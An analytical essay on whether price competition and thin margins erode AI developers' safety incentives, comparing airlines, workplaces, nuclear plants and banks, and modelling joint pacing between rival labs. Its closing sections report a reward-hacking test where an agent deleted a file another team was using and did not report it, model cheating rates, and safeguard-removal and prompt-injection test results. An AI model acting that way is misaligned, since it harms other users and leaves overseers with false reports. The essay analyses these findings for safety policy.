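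An earlier study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small and that a company can spend less on safety without breaking any rule an inspector would notice. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) supports them. It found that workplace safety got worse after companies broke the terms of a loan, which gives the lender more power over their spending. The study attributes the decline to the lender's pressure to cut costs.

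Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each workplace injury costs the employer about $99,000, partly because workers want higher pay for dangerous jobs. Companies short of cash still let injuries rise, probably because the benefits of safety spending come slowly and are hard to measure, as is also true of AI safety research.

Long contracts for computing power affect AI developers much as debt does. The workplace results therefore suggest that a developer with large commitments and little cash would be more likely to cut safety spending than one with the same margin and large cash reserves.

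### Nuclear power plants

From the late 1990s, parts of the United States stopped regulating the price that power plants could charge and let them compete. Utilities sold about half the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at reactors still owned by price-regulated utilities. Safety improved more at the sold reactors, which had fewer fires and unplanned changes in power and exposed their workers to less radiation. They also produced more electricity.

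In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners were more careful because they had more to lose from a shutdown. Nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to run, so they earned large operating profits in a market where the price depended on fossil fuel plants. Under the old rules, utilities could charge customers enough to cover their costs, which probably gave them less reason to avoid outages.

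Suppose a power plant produces 1,000 megawatts, sells electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour and spends $20 per megawatt-hour to run. If a safety problem shuts it down, the owner loses $720,000 a day. If the price falls to $25, the owner loses only $120,000 a day, and has less reason to pay for repairs that would prevent a shutdown.

This case shows that price competition can be compatible with safety, but it does not show the same for thin margins. Hausman warns that the result might not hold for a plant close to permanent closure, because an owner who expects no future profits may skip repairs. The explanation also depends on a regulator that can shut an unsafe plant down.

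The improvement is in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods used to study unplanned emergency shutdowns. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even Lei and Tsai found no sign that selling the plants made them more dangerous.

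Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, found that similar reforms affected the reliability of nuclear plants very differently from country to country, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. Reliability is only a rough guide to safety, but this variation is a reason not to expect the American result everywhere.

### Banks and the value of future profits

A bank's charter is its license to operate, and its charter value is the present value of its expected future profits, which it loses if it fails. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Keeley argued that the threat of this loss keeps profitable banks careful, and that growing competition had weakened the threat in the United States before the bank failures of the 1980s.

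Suppose a bank can make safe loans and earn 4 this year, or make risky ones that have a 50% chance of earning 20 and a 50% chance of ruining it. If it fails, the government repays the depositors, and the owners lose only the bank's future profits, worth V. Safe lending gives the owners 4 + V. Risky lending gives them half of 20 + V, or 10 + 0.5V on average. They prefer safe lending only if V is more than 12. If competition cuts V from 30 to 10, the same owners start to gamble. In general, they lend safely if

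V > (qG − S) / (1 − q)

where S is the profit from safe lending, G is the profit from a successful gamble and q is its chance of success.

Keeley tested the idea on large US banks, using the ratio of a bank's market value to the accounting value of its assets as a sign of its charter value. Banks with higher ratios had more capital to absorb losses. Part of this result may come from how he measured capital, because he used its market value, which, like the ratio, includes expected future profits. But these banks also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, so those depositors seem to have considered them safer.

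Boyd and De Nicolò's *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) reached the opposite conclusion by looking at borrowers. A bank with few competitors can charge high interest on loans. Borrowers then take more risks to earn enough to repay, and more of them default. Competition lowers interest rates, which makes borrowers more careful and banks safer.

Martinez-Miera and Repullo, in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (2010), modeled two opposing effects of competition between banks. Competition lowers interest rates on loans, which reduces defaults but also reduces what a bank earns from borrowers who repay, and it needs those earnings to cover its losses. In their model, the risk of failure can first fall and then rise as the number of banks grows.

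For example, suppose a bank with no other reserves makes 100 equal loans, earns a margin on each one that the borrower repays and loses half the amount of each one that defaults. These default figures are invented to show how the curve can arise:

| Margin on repaid loans | Defaults the bank can survive | Defaults it expects | Survivable defaults as a multiple of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 8 | 2.0 |
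| 5% | 9 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2% | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The bank is safest at a moderate margin. Cutting its margin from 10% to 5% makes it safer because defaults fall faster than its ability to absorb them, but the next cut leaves it with almost no protection against them.

Studies of real banks have not settled the dispute. *How Does Competition Affect Bank Risk-Taking?* (Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina, 2013) found that Spanish banks with more power to set loan prices had fewer bad loans, as Keeley would predict. But *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Zigraiova and Havranek, 2016) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found little connection between competition and stability on average. The results depended partly on how researchers measured competition and stability.

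The argument about borrowers has no obvious counterpart in AI, because a cheaper model gives its users no particular reason to behave more safely. Keeley's argument applies more easily. Anthropic's stock-market value rests mostly on profits it has yet to earn, so it has a lot to lose. Because those expected profits matter more than this quarter's margin, a short price war might do little to weaken its incentive to be careful. But that incentive exists only if the company expects an accident to cost it those profits.

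### How far the comparisons apply to AI

AI developers differ from these companies in four ways that affect how much the evidence can tell us about them.

| Industry | Who suffers most of the harm | Minimum safety standards | Accidents frequent enough to learn from | Race for a decisive prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Passengers and crew | Strict | Yes | No |
| Workplaces | Workers, with substantial costs to employers | Yes, with inspections | Yes | No |
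| Nuclear plants | Owners in small accidents, the public in a disaster | Strict | Only small accidents | No |
| Banks | Owners, deposit insurers and the wider economy | Yes, including capital requirements | Partly, since failures often come in waves | No |
| Frontier AI | Often people outside the company | Mostly voluntary | Everyday failures, but not catastrophes | Yes, in several economic models |

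Companies may pay only a small part of the total cost of their accidents. Rose's review describes a study of 62 fatal airline accidents between 1962 and 1985. After an accident, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.5% over two days, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. In nuclear power, the company's share of the harm varies enormously. *Preparing for the Improbable*, by Dubin and Rothwell, contrasts the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, where the public may have lost less than the plant's owner, with Chernobyl, where the damage outside the plant was vast.

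Much of the harm from AI can also fall on people outside the company developing it. If companies short of cash neglect even safety measures that would save them money, they may be quicker to neglect those that mainly protect outsiders. But high profits are a weaker safeguard against harm to outsiders, because the developer does not expect that harm to threaten its profits.

The most reassuring airline result is that profits hardly affected safety at the largest companies, but it may not apply to AI developers. If the reason is that large airlines could easily get money, the result should also apply to Google or Anthropic, but it does not apply to AI developers if the reason is close regulation. Rose's data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

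Some evidence suggests that regulation affects safety independently of profit. According to Rose's review, deaths per million passengers on small commuter airlines fell by more than half after US regulators tightened the rules for those airlines in the late 1970s. Much of the decline came from fewer accidents caused by equipment failure and pilot error. In nuclear power, *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with longer license reviews went on to have fewer reportable safety events. Both findings are correlations, but they suggest that thin margins would affect safety more in an industry without such rules.

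Airlines and nuclear plants can also learn from small failures before they have a large one. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of US nuclear plants in which recurring breakdowns fell from 4.5% to 1.8% of monthly events after risk assessments. AI developers can learn from everyday failures too. Grey and Segerie note that the AI Incident Database lists more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. But Grey and Segerie point out that humanity could not learn from an AI disaster it did not survive.

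Counting accidents would also be a poor way to tell whether thin margins are making AI more dangerous. Rose needed 726 annual records from airlines to detect an effect of about 7%, and those airlines averaged more than one accident a year. Four frontier developers would take more than 180 years to produce as many records. Hausman had the same difficulty with nuclear disasters and had to assume that plants with fewer small accidents were also less likely to have a very large one. That assumption might not hold for AI, because a developer could reduce everyday errors, which its customers notice, while cutting the research meant to prevent a catastrophe.

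Some AI developers also have far lower profit margins than companies in these industries had. In Rose's data for the early 1980s, average margins ranged from about −1% at small airlines to 2% at large ones. OpenAI spends about twice its revenue, so its margin is far too low for Rose's formula to apply.

The last difference, the race for a prize, could reverse the lesson from banking. Keeley's argument assumes that a careful bank keeps its future profits. A careful AI developer may lose them to a faster rival. Suppose it keeps them with probability w. In the earlier example, caution is now worth 4 + wV, while the gamble is still worth 10 + 0.5V. If w is 0.9, the developer is careful as long as V is more than 15. If w is 0.4, it gambles however large V is, and a larger V gives it more reason to gamble.

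Larger future profits make a developer more careful only if caution gives it a better chance of keeping them than speed does. An airline that grounds a plane for repairs loses some revenue, but it does not risk losing the industry to its rivals, as a developer that holds back a model might. The studies of airlines and workplaces are therefore better evidence of whether a developer will keep paying for safety staff and testing than of whether it will hold back a finished model.

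## Whether a developer needs profits and a lead to delay a release

A developer that holds back a finished model needs money from customers or investors to pay its bills while it waits. If it wants to be ahead of its rivals when it releases the model, it also needs a long enough lead. That lead depends on how fast rivals are moving, and extra money lengthens it only slowly.

Anthropic's finances give it much more room to delay a release than its lead does. Mowshowitz reads its October prospectus as showing $131 billion on hand, enough to cover more than a year of costs and commitments with no revenue. But CA23 (2026), in a critical LessWrong post titled *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects the company to have less than a month of lead when it most needs to stop and work on alignment.

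If a developer can pay its bills for S months and is L months ahead of its rivals, it can delay a release for the shorter of those two periods without running out of money or losing its lead. A price war reduces S, but this doesn't change how long a company in Anthropic's position can wait, because its L is much smaller than its S. A price war shortens the possible delay only for a developer whose money would run out before its rivals caught up.

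A developer that runs out of money during a delay may not survive, while one that loses its lead can recover with its next model if it has the money to build one. A developer with spare money can therefore keep delaying a release even after losing its lead, if its managers are willing to fall behind.

### Four combinations of slack and lead

| Position | Real or plausible case | What a long delay would probably cost |
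|---|---|---|
| Slack and a lead | OpenAI with GPT-4 in late 2022 | Some early sales |
| Slack but no lead | Anthropic in September 2026 | Customers, but not the company's survival |
| A lead but no slack | A startup with a breakthrough and three months of cash | Possibly the company itself |
| Neither | A loss-making developer, level with its rivals, that must soon raise money | Customers and investors at the same time |

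Anthropic's position in September 2026 suggests that a developer with ample money may still feel pressure to release a model when it is losing its lead. The company had more than $100 billion in the bank, and on September 12 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. A week later, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, described the company as considering releasing a new model to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had come out on September 3.

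Customers were already moving from Anthropic to OpenAI. According to 凤凰网's *消息称Anthropic拟于IPO前推出新AI模型，应对GPT-6 Astra竞争压力* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters report, Astra accounted for about 13% of business spending on AI and Claude Fable for about 8%. The swing was larger on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. 潘's *从“减速”到“加油”！Astra两周抢占13%份额，Anthropic考虑IPO前发布新模型应战* reports that Anthropic's share there was more than half from January to June but about 35% in the first week of September, when OpenAI's was about 65%. Astra had been out for only a few days by then, so some of the shift probably began earlier.

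Money was also a factor. 凤凰网 describes a debate inside Anthropic over whether to spend on new models or improve profits, while rising interest rates were making investors less patient. The company was also still assessing the safety of its next model. On September 22 it released Opus 5.5, which may have been that model.

### What past delays cost

Developers have held back models several times, mostly while losing money.

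| Model | Length of delay | Lead at the time | Finances at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of Claude, 2022–23 | Nearly a year | Ahead of the models then open to the public | Hardly any revenue, $580 million newly raised |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | About seven months | About a year, in hindsight | Losses, with Microsoft's backing |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | About three weeks | None over Chinese open-weight models | Losses, with up to $40 billion in new funding |
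| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Restricted access from the start | Probably two months or less over OpenAI | First quarterly operating profit |

Anthropic said in 2023 that it began offering the first Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. It gave up its lead to avoid speeding up the AI race. The delay may have been very expensive. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and won most of the consumer market, though nobody can know whether Claude would have done as well if released earlier.

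OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It spent much of that time on safety, including tests by more than 50 outside experts. Some of the work also made the model more useful, so the seven-month delay was not entirely a sacrifice. OpenAI probably lost few sales by waiting, because no rival sold anything comparable and ChatGPT grew very fast on an older model.

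By 2025 OpenAI had far more money and much closer rivals. In April of that year, the *Financial Times* reported that testers had days to check OpenAI's new models for dangerous abilities, whereas GPT-4's testers had had months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That may explain some of the change, but the comparison still suggests that testing time depends more on a company's lead than on its funding.

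In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed an open-weight model planned for release the following week. He wanted more safety tests because the company couldn't take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI released the model on August 5. The model was free, so the delay cost the company almost no revenue and may have protected sales of its paid models for a few weeks.

Claude Mythos Preview is a better test, because customers would have paid for it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the model to selected organizations, mainly those that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software, because it feared that others would use the same ability to break into computers. Anthropic's lead was short. A *Politico* article from early June, quoted by Currier (2026), already listed OpenAI's GPT 5.5-Cyber beside Mythos among the new models that worried officials, and estimated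 that the United States had at most six to 12 months before China could compete.

Anthropic gave up revenue by restricting Mythos, but probably less than it seems. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that it was short of computing power. It could therefore use chips that were not running Mythos to serve buyers of its other models. Investors did not object either. The funding round in late May valued Anthropic at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its models by calling them dangerous. If they are right, the restriction may have recovered some of the lost revenue.

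Developers can also delay a model before they train it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off training a new frontier model for more than a month to improve its defenses against theft of the weights. In this case the delay served both safety and profit, since a thief could turn a stolen model into a cheap rival.

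Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The delays of the first Claude and Mythos both fit that description. Neither shows that a developer needs profits to wait, because Anthropic had almost no sales in 2022 and had only just begun to make a profit in April 2026, and investors' money was enough to support both delays.

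The evidence on lead time is weaker. Companies announce their delays but rarely disclose cutting a test short, so the known cases make developers look more patient than they are. In none of these cases did a developer that was level with its rivals withhold a finished, saleable model from every customer for several months.

### Safety frameworks that depend on what rivals do

Several developers' safety frameworks allow them to relax their safeguards if other developers do not match them. OpenAI added such a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective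 than the other developer.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer. The company warns that its decision to adopt the precautions may depend on whether others across the field adopt similar ones.

Anthropic initially made a firmer promise. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it committed to pausing development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls this the only commitment in the policy that bound the company.

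Anthropic weakened the policy in steps. Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced some numerical limits with descriptions that left more to Anthropic's judgment. It also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. SaferAI, an organization that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 within a week, and to 1.7 a year later, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

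Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic replaced it with nonbinding public safety goals, regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". *Time* also reported that Anthropic had made a new, narrower commitment to delay development if its leaders both considered the risk of catastrophe significant and believed the company was leading the race.

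That condition makes waiting depend explicitly on lead time and leaves out profit. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it promised to pause, according to Tech Trenches. In the month it withdrew the promise, it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the withdrawal. The company may have become less willing to wait because it had more to gain from winning.

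The newsletter Memorandum describes Anthropic's reasoning as coherent, since one developer stopping on its own might only change who leads the race. It adds that every participant in every arms race has reasoned the same way. The argument is also hard for outsiders to test, because the developer itself judges whether its rivals are careless enough to justify an exception.

Cheap open-weight models could trigger these clauses without reducing anyone's profits. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves, so a sufficiently powerful open-weight model would almost always lack protection comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI would still have to show that relaxing its own rules added little risk, which would be easier if the models already available to everyone were more dangerous.

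### "Pacing the Frontier" and the conditions for slowing down

If no developer will slow down without its rivals, the obvious answer is for them to slow down together. Employees of the leading AI companies published a petition with this aim, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28, 2026. It had more than 1,200 signers the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and almost 1,400 by September. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed it.

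The signers request an international effort concerning "automated AI development", meaning AI that does AI research. SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* quotes the one-sentence request in full. The signers do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives this as one reason so many people could sign, since they could agree on preparing for a slowdown without agreeing on whether to begin one.

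That same week, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among developers that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both cooperated than if neither did.

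In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on developers to agree immediately on a joint framework for pacing. They argued that safety research had to get ahead of the race for capability first.

In June, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower development if its peers around the world agreed and someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic took the same position with investors in the October prospectus, except on outside evaluators.

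The prospectus also explains why Anthropic would find it hard to do more. It tells investors that the company's success depends largely on having the best frontier models. It also warns, in a passage Mills quotes, that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't mean that Anthropic plans to let this happen. But if a company sells shares by promoting its lead, it will disappoint shareholders if it gives up that lead.

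Amodei also wants to stay ahead because he believes that a careful company does more to raise other companies' standards when it is the leader. In his view, they move towards its standards because they compete with it for staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In his November essay he went slightly beyond the prospectus and described some first steps that Anthropic had taken alone towards the legislation he proposes. Gan estimates that one developer's restraint brings only about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule.

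### When two rivals can slow down together

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, analyzes when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In the model, each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A company's capability is the sum of its past progress.

The model also contains a safety threshold, the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can currently handle. The threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, which is slower than capability grows when the firms race. There is no danger while the best AI model is below the threshold, but once it is above, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. If the firms pause after that point, the danger continues until the threshold catches up with the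 existing AI model.

A firm's profit is proportional to

exp(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. If one unit of capability is a month of progress at full speed, α is the rate at which a month of the firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which a month of its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when both advance.

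The results are easiest to see if the risk of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ per month. Suppose also that firms discount future profits at a monthly rate r, and that two equally capable firms start at the threshold.

1. If both firms pace themselves, moving exactly as fast as the threshold, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without any risk. Each firm is worth 1 / (r − g(α − β)) times its current profit.
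2. If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but may end at any time. Each firm is worth 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)) times its current profit.
3. Pacing together is worth more than racing together if λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β).
4. If a leader slows to the speed of the threshold while its rival keeps racing, its profit grows at only gα − β for as long as it stays ahead. It still prefers this to racing if λ is greater than (1 − g)α.

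These two cutoffs divide the possible levels of risk into three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), firms race. Either of them would gain by breaking an agreement to pace.
- Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, and paces if it expects the other to pace.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.

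When the risk grows with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would give racing the same value.

In the middle region, a company may lose by slowing down alone but gain if everyone slows down. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows until its racing rival catches up earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing throughout. If the rival also slows down once it has caught up, both firms do better than in a race. The threat of a race can sustain an agreement to slow down if each firm goes slowly as long as the other does and races forever after any breach.

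This kind of cooperation does not require a large lead. The leader gives up its lead by waiting at or near the threshold until the other firm catches up. It will do this only if safety is not too far behind. If the best model is already far above the threshold, a pause would have to last so long, with the danger continuing throughout, that the leader prefers to keep racing.

### How falling margins change the incentive to pace

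In this model, halving both firms' profits at every level of capability does not change whether they pace or race, because it halves the value of both options. Their choice depends on how much more a better AI system earns and how much a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits.

The table applies the formulas to invented monthly figures, with a 1.5% risk of disaster per month above the threshold and a 5% discount rate.

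| Change | α | β | g | Only racing below | Universal racing ends above | Result at 1.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 8% | 0.5 | 1.0% | 5.0% | Racing or pacing |
| All profits halve | 10% | 8% | 0.5 | 1.0% | 5.0% | Racing or pacing |
| Better models earn less extra | 9% | 8% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 4.5% | Racing or pacing |
| Profits come mainly from the newest models | 12% | 8% | 0.5 | 2.0% | 6.0% | Racing only |
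| Safety research slows down | 10% | 8% | 0.2 | 1.6% | 8.0% | Racing only |

A price war could make pacing easier or harder. If cheap models become good enough for most work, customers will pay a smaller premium for a better one, which lowers α and makes pacing possible at lower levels of risk. But if price cuts leave only the newest models profitable, as the comparison with generic drugs suggests, α rises and pacing may become impossible.

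When customers switch easily, a rival's progress does a firm more damage, which raises β. If β rises from 8% to 9% in the example, the lower cutoff falls from 1% to 0.5%, because two firms that keep taking customers from each other gain little when both race. The upper cutoff does not move, so racing remains as stable as before.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that the threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms spend, so safety budgets enter the model only indirectly, through g. If thin margins did lead developers to do less safety research, g would fall. In the last row of the table, that fall is enough to rule out pacing, because each firm would have to give up more growth to stay within the threshold.

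Neither firm can run out of money in the model, but the discount rate captures some of the effect of profit slack, since a company that needs cash soon cares less about profits several years away. When the risk keeps rising during a race, a more patient firm has more reason to pace itself, because the greatest danger comes late.

### Why hidden capabilities make joint pacing fragile

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see exactly how capable the other's models are. Real developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a company could break an agreement in secret. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between a firm developing a capability and deploying it, and its rival first sees the capability at deployment.

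During the lag, a cheating firm races while its rival continues to pace. If the threshold moves at half of full speed and the lag is six months, the cheating firm is three months ahead before anyone notices. The rival can start racing too, but it cannot make up those three months, and the cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster happens. So when the risk is between the two cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough. It fails at any lag when the risk is below the lower cutoff, and can last at any lag when the risk is above the upper one.

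With the figures in the first row of the table, pacing holds if the lag is at most about three months. If the firms discount future profits at 3% a month instead of 5%, the limit rises to about six months. Profit slack does help here, because a developer that can wait for its profits has less to gain from cheating. An agreement between two such developers can therefore survive with less inspection.

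Outside evaluators working within a company could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. Fudenberg and Koh give METR, an organization that tests frontier models, as an example. Bringing in such evaluators is also the part of Amodei's plan that Anthropic adopted on its own, and the White House accord encouraged other developers to do something similar. Evaluators at Anthropic can reassure OpenAI that Anthropic is keeping to an agreement, but Anthropic would need evaluators at OpenAI to get the same assurance.

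## Whether price competition moves users to developers with weaker safeguards

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to slow down and inspect each other, their customers could leave for a cheaper developer outside the agreement. Some people who defend healthy margins expect price competition to move work to companies that test their models less and whose models refuse fewer requests. For this to happen, users have to switch to cheaper models, and the developers of those models have to be less careful.

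### How much work has moved

Chinese developers are the main suppliers of cheap open-weight models. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in *Two Loops* (2026) that Chinese developers charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products. By March, Alibaba's Qwen models and versions others built from them were the largest model family on Hugging Face. Chinese models also dominated usage rankings there and on OpenRouter, according to The News' *China’s open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models.

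These figures probably overstate the shift. Downloads are free, so a programmer may download ten models and use one. OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare models and switch between them. (Anthropic's and OpenAI's September shares there add up to about 100%, so they seem to cover only those two companies.) Revenue figures understate the shift, because a company that runs an open model on rented servers pays the model's developer nothing. This explains part of the gap that Brookings reported between closed models' share of revenue and their share of usage.

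The most detailed evidence about individual buyers comes from a joint November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026). Investigators obtained documents and briefings from three American companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) and Bot Mutiny give the main figures.

| Company | Chinese models it uses | Known scale |
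|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen | About 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| DoorDash | 25 model families | At least $5,000 in computing and running costs for each family |
| Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor | A Moonshot model, as the base for its own Composer 2 | The flagship model in Cursor |

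The $5,000 threshold in the DoorDash figure is low. Twenty-five model families at that level would total only $125,000, so the company may use many Chinese models without relying heavily on any of them. DoorDash told investigators that replacing one model could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

The report's two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, have an interest in the matter because they want the government to support American open-weight models and keep Chinese ones out of federal contract work. When they opened the inquiry in April, they already said that Airbnb's and Anysphere's choices threatened critical infrastructure (House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026)). They announced the results under a headline accusing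 China of trying to get American companies "addicted" (House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026)). They also consulted frontier developers, whose models compete with the Chinese ones. The Chinese government also has an interest, and in August its newspaper quoted experts who called the inquiry politically driven (Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026)).

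The usage figures come from the companies, which had little reason to exaggerate them, so they are more reliable than the chairmen's judgments about danger. But the three companies were chosen as examples, so their figures cannot show how common the practice is.

The chairmen found that, besides low prices, companies wanted models that they could customize and that performed nearly as well as the best. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) describes a July letter in which the chairmen had already accepted the same reasons. Airbnb and Anysphere chose their models before the price cuts that began in June, so the cuts cannot have caused those choices.

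Users may also move a lot of their work to a better model even when it isn't cheaper. They did so in September with GPT-6 Astra, which had the same token prices as Anthropic's Fable.

### What is known about the cheaper developers' safeguards

Safety frameworks differed widely even before the price war. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for deciding when a developer could safely release a model's weights. Meta had a framework but released its most advanced open-weight models that year without publishing an assessment against it. The French developer Mistral had published only a policy for screening what users type, with no tests of dangerous capabilities. One company could therefore release a model that another would have considered too dangerous to release.

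China has had rules for generative AI since 2023, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focused more on content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected behavior.

Independent tests are better evidence than frameworks, because a developer can publish a good framework and ignore it. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published tests of three DeepSeek models. The most secure of the three complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers tried to defeat its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey hostile instructions planted in the material they were working on. DeepSeek has since replaced those models, and the US government, which ran the tests,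 was openly promoting American AI at the time.

In a newer case described in the House report, an American developer reported in September 2026 that the latest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, could build complete cyberattacks on its own about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber work. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the model originally refused about 95% of harmful requests. Testers reduced that to 3–6% for an estimated $4,400. Zhipu's safeguards therefore worked until someone modified the model, and a more careful developer releasing the same weights would have had much the same problem.

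### How often agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

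Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 such scenarios, repeating each version five times. The table combines its figures with those in Faisal's article.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | Closed | 8.0% |
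| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Closed | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | Closed | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Several, including Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot | Open | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | Closed | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | Closed | 62.8% |

The open-weight models cheated much more often than the latest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, which supports the fear about cheap alternatives. But the two worst models were closed and American. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Nvidia, which is also American and extremely profitable, among the open-weight developers near the bottom. A customer who avoided Chinese models could still choose an agent that cheats in half its runs.

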